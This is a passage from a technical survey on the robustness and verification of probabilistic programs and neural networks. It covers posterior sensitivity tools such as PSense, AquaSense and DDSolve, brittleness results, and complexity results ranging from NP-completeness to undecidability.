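| Tosses | Posterior moves, gap in the prior | Posterior moves, smooth prior |
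|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |

With more data, the smooth prior has less influence on the posterior, while the tiny gap becomes decisive. The gap is still the much smaller change in total variation distance, because that distance doesn't depend on where in the prior the change occurs.

For one kind of change, Peter Huber found the exact range of posterior probabilities in 1973. Replace a share $\epsilon$ of the prior by any other distribution. The posterior probability of an event $A$ can then rise from $P(A)$ to at most

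$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,Z\,P(A) + \epsilon\, m}{(1-\epsilon)\,Z + \epsilon\, m},$$

where $m$ is the largest weight of any parameter value in $A$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 heads in 100 tosses, the probability that the coin favours heads stays between 0.46 and 0.54. With 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72. Interval methods such as GuBPI can bound all the quantities in this formula. A verifier could therefore prove robustness to every such change of prior from one analysis of the original program.

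### Brittleness under tiny changes to the model

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan published results in 2015 that seem to contradict all stability bounds. They call two models close if they give nearly the same distribution over possible data for every parameter value. By this definition, an arbitrarily small change to the model can move the posterior average of a quantity almost anywhere in the range that the prior allows, if the data are precise enough.

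For example, suppose 100 tosses of the coin gave a particular sequence with 50 heads. A fair coin produces this sequence with probability $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \cdot 10^{-31}$, and any other coin produces it with a smaller probability. Suppose we then change the program so that coins with a bias below 0.9 never produce this sequence, and spread the freed probability over the other sequences. This changes no data distribution by more than $8 \cdot 10^{-31}$, but the posterior now lies entirely above 0.9, even though half the tosses were tails.

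Sprungk explains why this does not contradict the stability bounds. The bounds depend on the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods at the observed data, which is infinite here because the likelihood of the observed sequence drops to zero for most coins.

A second brittleness result applies when we know only a few facts about the prior, such as its mean. Suppose we know only that the average bias of a coin is 0.5. One such prior puts nearly all its probability on coins that always show heads or always show tails, and a tiny remainder on coins with bias 0.9. One head and one tail rule out the extreme coins, so the posterior puts all its probability on a bias of 0.9. The stability bounds do not cover this case either, because they apply to priors close to a given one, and priors with the same mean can be far apart.

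The perturbation set determines which result applies. The stability bounds apply when the program is fixed and only a reading or a prior parameter changes. Brittleness is an obstacle to any claim meant to cover every modelling error that tests could miss, because no feasible number of tests can detect a difference of $10^{-30}$. However, the altered coin program singles out the one sequence that later occurred, which an ordinary modelling mistake is very unlikely to do.

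### Exact distances with PSense

The stability bounds are often too loose for a particular program, and Cvetković and Lie note that the constants in them can be hard to compute. *PSense*, by Huang, Wang and Misailovic, calculates the distance between the original and changed posteriors. It adds an unknown $\epsilon$ to one number in the program, such as a prior parameter or an observed value. The inference system PSI then derives a formula for the posterior, and Mathematica uses it to derive a formula for the distance.

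One of their examples tosses three fair coins, observes at least two heads and asks whether the first coin shows heads. The answer is yes with probability 0.75. If the first coin has probability $0.5 + \epsilon$ instead, the posterior probability changes by

$$\frac{3\,|\epsilon|}{4\,(1+\epsilon)}.$$

The formula holds for every $\epsilon$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. If the parameter may change by 10%, the worst case is $\epsilon = -0.05$, which changes the probability by 0.0395. The denominator comes from conditioning, and without the observation the change would be proportional to $\epsilon$. PSense can also find the largest $\epsilon$ that keeps the change below a given limit.

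Huang and colleagues tested PSense on 66 programs with a limit of ten minutes per distance. The table gives the results for total variation distance.

| What changes | Type of program | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior parameter | discrete | 127 of 168 | 19 s |
| Prior parameter | continuous or mixed | 55 of 138 | 88 s |
| Observation | discrete | 28 of 32 | 4 s |
| Observation | continuous or mixed | 11 of 19 | 57 s |

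PSense had to integrate numerically for the continuous programs, so those results are approximate. The tool changes one number at a time, and the test programs are short, averaging 17 lines.

### A grid instead of algebra

PSense fails on continuous programs mainly because many integrals have no closed form. *AquaSense*, by Zhou, Huang and Misailovic, replaces the integrals with sums. The tool divides the range of each random variable into equal steps, computes the weight at every grid point and divides each weight by the total. It repeats this for several values of $\epsilon$ and interpolates between the results.

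In one example, the prior in a regression program restricts a slope to values between $-1$ and 1. Raising the upper limit to 1.2 moves the posterior average by only 0.01. A large move would have indicated that the prior was excluding slopes that the data support.

AquaSense returned results for all 45 prior parameters in 12 programs, while PSense returned results for 11. The discrete results were exact up to rounding. For 31 of the 34 continuous parameters, the average error was either below 5% or negligible in absolute terms, and the analysis took at most 40 seconds. Zhou and colleagues report that AquaSense was on average 18 times faster than PSense on continuous programs, but this average covers only the three parameters PSense could solve, and PSense was faster on one of them.

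AquaSense doesn't give guaranteed bounds. Its error provably vanishes as the grid becomes infinitely fine, if all variables have bounded ranges, but there is no error bound for a particular grid. In the tests, Zhou and colleagues refined the grid until the result was close to a known answer, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The interval methods of the previous section are sound on any grid because they bound the weight on each piece. For both AquaSense and the interval methods, the number of cells needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

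### Derivatives are cheap but can miss a jump

For larger models, statisticians can compute the derivative of a posterior average with respect to a prior parameter. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan do this in *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes* for variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by optimisation. Because the gradient is zero at the optimum, they can solve a system of linear equations to find how far a small change to the prior shifts the optimum, without refitting the model.

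They applied the method to a model of microcredit programmes in developing countries. Fitting the model and computing all the sensitivities took 45 seconds, whereas a single run of a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler, which explores the posterior by a long random walk, took 15 minutes. The conclusions depended strongly on one prior parameter and hardly at all on another. For a small change to the influential parameter, the predicted change closely matched the one found with the sampler.

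Giordano later built a similar tool for Stan that reuses existing samples. In the blog post *Static sensitivity analysis*, he suggests that a model has a problem if a plausible change to a prior parameter moves a posterior mean by more than one posterior standard deviation. This test assumes that the mean changes linearly over the whole range of plausible prior values, which users can check only by refitting the model.

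A derivative can reveal that a posterior is sensitive, but a small derivative doesn't prove that it is robust. In the sensor example with $s = 0.1$, the probability of $+1$ at a reading of $-0.05$ is 0.00005 and its slope is 0.009. The derivative therefore predicts that raising the reading by 0.1 will increase the probability by 0.0009, but the probability actually rises to 0.99995.

### Proving that two posteriors differ

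A proof that two posteriors are far apart can also refute a robustness claim. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2025), in *Refuting Equivalence in Probabilistic Programs with Conditioning*, find such proofs automatically. They first rewrite the program to remove the conditioning. The new program records the weight $W$ of each run, keeps the result with probability $W/M$, where $M$ is an upper bound on all weights, and otherwise starts again. It has the same output distribution as the original program.

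Their tool then searches for a function of the output whose average is provably larger for one program than for the other. It proved a difference for 34 of 41 pairs of programs, in 12 seconds on average, while PSI combined with Mathematica did so for 12 pairs. For 26 pairs, their tool also gave a lower bound on the Kantorovich distance. In 30 of the 41 pairs, one program was a copy of the other with one distribution slightly changed, which is the situation in a robustness claim.

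The rewriting might make it possible to apply the expected-sensitivity calculus to programs with conditioning. But two runs with different data may accept a result on different attempts, and they then take different branches, which the calculus handles poorly.

### Heavy tails limit the pull of an outlier

Programmers can also make the posterior itself less sensitive. Suppose a program estimates a mean from readings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A reading's influence on the estimate is the slope of its log-likelihood, $d/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the reading's distance from the current estimate. This influence has no upper limit, so one bad reading can move the estimate any distance.

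The Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian in the middle but gives extreme values far more probability. With $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the force is

$$\frac{(\nu + 1)\,d}{\nu\sigma^2 + d^2}.$$

Under Student-t noise with scale $\sigma$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, a reading's pull on the location parameter grows with the distance between them up to $\sigma\sqrt{\nu}$, then falls. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\nu = 4$, a reading at distance 2 pulls with force 1.25, and one at distance 100 pulls with force 0.05. Under Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$, the forces would be 2 and 100. With Student-t noise, a very distant reading therefore has little effect on the posterior, as if it were a mistake.

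If the sensor program uses this distribution with $s = 0.1$, the slope of the posterior probability of $+1$ at a reading of 0 drops from 50 to 2.4, and a reading of 0.01 raises that probability only to 0.52. A clear reading, such as 0.9, still favours $+1$ by about 45,000 to 1.

In *ASTRA*, Huang, Dutta and Misailovic tested this change and four others on 24 Stan programs. One of the others gives each data point an adjustable weight, and another adds a separate group for outliers. They corrupted the data in three ways, fitted each program to the corrupted data and measured how well it predicted the original data.

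The changes helped most against outliers. With 10% of the data corrupted, the Student-t distribution reduced the average squared error by a factor of 3.3 under variational inference. The gains were much smaller when the corruption shifted a fifth of the data to form a hidden group, and practically zero when it skewed all the data. Regression models benefited most, while several time-series models were already insensitive to outliers.

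Using the Student-t distribution made variational inference 1.04 to 2.2 times slower, depending on the type of model, and made NUTS, Stan's MCMC sampler, 2.4 to 6.1 times slower. The largest slowdown came from giving each data point its own noise level, which made NUTS 30 times slower on mixture models.

These measurements used random corruption, so they give no guarantee against data that an attacker has chosen. They also mix two effects, because a change to the program can alter the posterior or merely help the algorithm find it. For one mixture model, the best change reduced the error 27-fold under variational inference, but no change helped under NUTS. Since the program and the type of corruption were the same, most of the 27-fold gain probably came from helping variational inference find the posterior. Huang and colleagues attribute such gains to cases where the original program failed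 to converge.

### From the posterior to the sampler's output

A proof about the posterior carries over to the computed answer only if the inference algorithm is accurate. Let $e(y)$ be the total variation distance between the posterior for data $y$ and the distribution that the algorithm actually samples from. By the triangle inequality, the outputs for $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most

$$e(y) + TV\big(\text{post}(\cdot \mid y),\, \text{post}(\cdot \mid y')\big) + e(y').$$

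If a verifier proves that the posterior moves by at most 0.05 and both errors are at most 0.1, the output distribution moves by at most 0.25. But $e$ must be small for every data set in the perturbation set, and users rarely have a proven bound on $e$ for even one.

Sprungk's bound can supply part of $e$. Many scientific programs replace a slow simulation with a faster approximation. If the approximation changes $\Phi$ by 0.01 on average and the evidence is 0.1, the posterior moves by at most 0.1. The sampler's own errors add to this.

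These errors can be larger than the effect being measured. Huang and colleagues changed a parameter by 10% and compared PSense's exact sensitivities with estimates from 1,000 MCMC samples. In 35 of 86 cases, the estimated change in the average was more than two standard errors from the exact value, whereas chance alone would produce about four such cases.

A stable output doesn't prove that the posterior is stable, either. Suppose a posterior has two narrow peaks near $-1$ and $+1$, whose probabilities depend on the reading as in the sensor example. A sampler that starts near $-1$ and moves in small steps may never reach the other peak. If it doesn't, it keeps returning values near $-1$ as the reading rises from $-0.02$ to 0.02, while the true probability of the peak near $+1$ rises from 0.02 to 0.98. The output is robust to this change in the reading, but it is almost entirely wrong at the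 second reading.

One can avoid the gap by analysing the sampler instead of the posterior. A sampler is itself a probabilistic program, and usually one without conditioning, so the methods for expected sensitivity apply to it. For a Gaussian posterior centred on the reading $y$, a simple sampler repeats the step

```
x := x - a*(x - y) + noise
```

with a step size $a$ between 0 and 1. Let two runs start at the same point and share their noise, but use readings $y$ and $y'$. Each step multiplies the distance between the runs by $1 - a$ and adds at most $a\,|y - y'|$, so the distance never exceeds $|y - y'|$. The sampler therefore has expected sensitivity 1 after any number of steps, even if it stops long before it reaches the posterior. But this proof works because every step pulls the two runs together, which generally fails if the posterior has several peaks.

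## How much harder does randomness make verification?

Finding out whether a ReLU network violates a requirement is already hard in the worst case. Making the input random turns this into a counting problem, which is even harder to solve exactly, and loops can make verification impossible in general. But sampling can approximate many probabilities quickly, however large the network is, so a claim about probabilities is sometimes easier to check than a claim about every input.

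### Finding one violating input

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. Deciding whether any input in the perturbation set gives a forbidden output is such a problem, since one such input proves that the answer is "yes". An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all instances of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists think there is none.

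Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that network verification is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

$$(X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor \lnot X_3) \land (\lnot X_2 \lor X_3 \lor X_4),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

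- "Not $a$" becomes $1 - a$.
- "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - a - b - c)$. This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- The last layer adds up the results of the three brackets. The forbidden output is 3, which means that all brackets are true.

A violating input is then a solution of the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT fast.

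However, a network's inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If all inputs are ½, every bracket gives 1, even in a formula that has no solution. Katz and co-authors added a test to exclude such inputs, but ½ passes it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this part of the proof. A test in *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also works. It requires

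$$\mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac12) + \mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12 - x) - \tfrac12 = 0,$$

which is true only for $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

Sälzer and Lange closed a second gap. A violating input is a useful proof only if it has few enough digits to check quickly. They showed that if a violating input exists, a short one does too, because once we know which ReLUs are on, the rest is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Verification is therefore fast if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Branch and bound also relies on this reduction to linear programs.

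Verification can be hard even for small networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved the same for networks with one input and four neurons per layer, if many layers are allowed. Their proof stores all the truth values in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its difficulty is unknown with two or three.

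Verification is easier when a network has few inputs and few layers. A network with $d$ inputs, $h$ hidden layers and $n$ neurons has at most roughly $n^{hd}$ linear pieces, and a verifier can check them one by one. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this bound is 10,000 with two inputs and $10^{20}$ with ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can do much better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

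### Lipschitz constants are hard even to approximate

Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even if the network has only one hidden layer.

With two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Let $g$ be a network with one hidden layer and $g(0) = 0$. Deciding whether $g$ is ever positive is NP-hard. Adding another ReLU gives $f = \mathrm{relu}(g)$. If $g$ is never positive, $f$ is always 0 and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so an estimate correct to within any factor would distinguish the two cases. Jordan and Dimakis proved a related result, that under the exponential time hypothesis no fast algorithm can guarantee an error factor much smaller than the size of the network. The guaranteed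 factor of 1.783 from an earlier section applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

These results concern the worst case over all possible networks. Trained networks can be much easier to verify. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances at VNN-COMP 2026.

### From finding violations to counting them

If the input is random, a verifier must determine the total probability of the violating inputs. Of the 16 possible assignments to the formula above, 10 satisfy it. If each of the network's four inputs is a fair coin toss, the probability of a violation is 10/16. A tool that computed such probabilities exactly could count the solutions of any formula.

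The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that counting solutions is at least as hard as finding one, because a count shows whether any exist. Counting is probably much harder, because Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a fast counting algorithm would also give a fast way to solve problems with any fixed number of alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions.

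*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting a network's violations is #P-complete if the inputs lie on a finite grid. For continuous inputs, the volume of the unsafe region replaces the count, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that computing this volume is #P-hard for both feedforward and recurrent networks.

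A verifier may only need to know whether the probability exceeds a threshold, but this is also hard to decide. Bournez and colleagues proved that deciding whether more than half of a network's inputs meet a condition is complete for PP, the class of such majority questions, even with only three neurons per layer. Their proof covers inputs that encode true and false values, and they leave the case of arbitrary real inputs open.

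Exact probabilities can be hard even without any ReLUs. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and we want the probability that a weighted sum $a \cdot x$ is at most $b$. This is the volume of a polytope, a cube with one corner region cut off by a plane. If all weights are positive, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n!\,a_1 \cdots a_n} \sum_{v \in \{0,1\}^n} (-1)^{v_1 + \dots + v_n} \max(0,\; b - a \cdot v)^n,$$

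which has $2^n$ terms. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing such volumes is #P-hard. With Gaussian inputs, by contrast, this probability has a simple formula. The difficulty therefore depends on the distribution as well as the network.

### Which approximations are still feasible?

About 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the network. Sampling is inadequate only when the error must be small relative to the probability itself. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, the probability of a violation is $2^{-100}$, and no feasible number of samples is likely to find it. Even distinguishing such a probability from zero is NP-hard.

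Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a fast randomised algorithm that approximates the volume of any single convex region. But a network's unsafe inputs can be spread across exponentially many such regions.

Exact counting soon becomes too slow. Marzari and colleagues count violations by repeatedly halving the input box, as PV does, but check each piece with a complete verifier. This took 3.3 to 3.9 hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and did not finish within 24 hours with five inputs.

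Their approximate method, CountingProVe, keeps a random half after each cut, counts the violations in the small box that remains, and scales the result up. It repeats this 350 times and uses the smallest estimate, reduced slightly, as a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence. It gets an upper bound by counting the safe inputs in the same way. For one ACAS Xu network, it found in four hours that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs violate the requirement. But ordinary sampling also gives a statistical guarantee, and about 13,000 random inputs would give an equally narrow interval in well under a second.

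### Loops can make bounds undecidable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every instance, even with unlimited time. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Bounding a program's average result is at least as hard. Suppose a program sets $x$ to 0, runs any program $P$, and then sets $x$ to 1. With runs that never stop counted as 0, the average final value of $x$ is 1 if $P$ stops and 0 otherwise.

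Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, worked out what random choices add to this difficulty, and later extended the work with Christoph Matheja. They found that lower bounds on an average are easier to verify than upper bounds. If the true average is above 5, a computer can eventually confirm it. It follows every sequence of coin tosses for more and more steps, adds up the results of the finished runs, each multiplied by its probability, and stops when the total exceeds 5. If the true average is below 5, this procedure never confirms it, because the unfinished runs could still add more. Deciding upper bounds would remain impossible even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem.

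Randomness also makes termination harder to verify. Suppose a program tosses a coin until it shows heads, counts the tails in $n$, and then runs $P$ on $n$. Every $n$ has a positive probability, so the program terminates with probability 1 only if $P$ stops on every input. Verifying termination for this one program therefore involves infinitely many runs of $P$. Kaminski and Katoen proved that deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates with probability 1 is just as hard for one given input as for all inputs. Deciding whether its average running time is finite on every input is even harder.

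The die puzzle from an earlier section shows the same difference between lower and upper bounds. Following more throws was enough to bound the probability of an event from both sides, but an upper bound on the average number of throws required a loop invariant. No tool can find a suitable invariant for every program, but many can find one for common kinds of loop.

### Do recurrent networks have the same problem?

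A feedforward network always stops after a fixed number of steps and has finitely many linear pieces, so verification is decidable, though it may take exponential time.

A recurrent network applies the same layers in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proved that repeating a ReLU network with four neurons per layer is enough to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The base-4 digits of two numbers store the machine's memory, and a fixed number of passes through the network performs one step of the machine. Another number permanently flags starting points that don't encode a valid memory, so the result covers ordinary boxes of inputs.

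The difficulty of checking whether the network can reach a forbidden state depends on how the number of passes is limited. The problem is NP-complete if its description is at least as long as the maximum number of passes. If the limit is written in ordinary digits, the problem takes at least exponential time in the worst case, since 20 digits can describe almost $10^{20}$ passes. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable.

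The proof requires numbers with unlimited digits. Four 32-bit numbers have at most $2^{128}$ combinations, so the problem is decidable for a real computer, but there are far too many states to check them all. Special structure can also help, as with the Mamba certificates for texts of any length. A verifier for a controller that runs for 50 steps can treat it as a network 50 times as deep.

### Decision diagrams for probabilistic programs

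Automatic tools can handle many useful programs despite undecidability. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDSolve, which works backwards through a program with discrete random choices to compute the average outcome for every starting state.

One of their examples goes through a list of $N$ numbers. For each positive number, it tosses a fair coin and sets $x$ to 0 if the coin lands heads. If $k$ numbers are positive, the average final value of $x$ is its initial value divided by $2^k$. Treating every combination of positive and non-positive numbers separately takes $2^N$ cases, or about a million for 20 numbers. But the result depends only on how many numbers are positive. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which paths can merge when the rest of the calculation is the same.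 For 20 numbers, it needs only 210 questions and 21 possible results.

DDSolve also uses a theorem prover to remove paths whose conditions contradict each other. In an example with 40 loop iterations, this reduced the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. This pruning was essential for proofs by induction, but often took more time than it saved when DDSolve unrolled loops.

DDSolve handled a network protocol with up to 25 participants and some list programs with hundreds of entries, while Caesar, a leading tool of this kind, could handle only 5 participants and 5 entries. Caesar was still faster on most of its own small test programs, which it solved in under 0.1 seconds.

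DDSolve's results can express a form of robustness, for example that a bad outcome has a probability of at most 0.05 for every starting state in a region. But the user has to supply the bound to be proved and, for proofs by induction, rewrite nested loops as single ones. DDSolve analyses one run at a time, so it doesn't compute the distance between the outputs of two runs.

### How far do the methods reach in practice?

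The table lists some of the largest published cases from this and earlier sections. "Certain" means the guarantee does not depend on sampling, though rounding errors can still affect it.

| Method | Large published case | Guarantee | Human effort | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-100 residual network, 3,072 inputs | certain, for every input in the set | state the property, often train for verification | undecided ReLUs, memory |
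| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | certain, within a radius | design and train a special network | loss of accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | ImageNet classifiers | statistical, within a radius | train on noisy images | many runs per image |
| Splitting the input box | rocket controller, 9 inputs | certain, for a probability | choose an input distribution | number of inputs |
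| *BaB-prob* | CIFAR-100 networks, 3,072 inputs | statistical, for a probability | choose an input distribution | probabilities of slanted regions |
| Boxes of random weights | MNIST, 512 hidden neurons | certain, for a probability | train a narrow posterior | number of weights |
| GuBPI | pedestrian program, 84 minutes | certain, for a posterior | write the program | random draws and paths |
| DDSolve | protocol with 25 participants | certain, for every starting state | supply a bound | pruning |
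| Relational logics | gradient descent, any number of examples | certain, for pairs of inputs | write the proof | finding couplings and invariants |

The rows can't be ranked because they measure size in different units, such as protocol participants and pixels, and a proof for any number of training examples has no largest case. The time limits also range from two minutes to a day, and a tool may verify a large system listed in the table only some of the time. For instance, *BaB-prob* solved 57% of its CIFAR-100 problems, and PROVEN had already solved 49% with a single linear bound.

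More hardware helps with some bottlenecks, such as memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split a network with a layer of 262,144 neurons between two graphics processors, which cut the peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. On deeper networks, this method made the bounds much looser. A second method, which splits only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged and saved 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks. But if each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, doubling the number of processors makes it possible to handle only one more ReLU in the same time.
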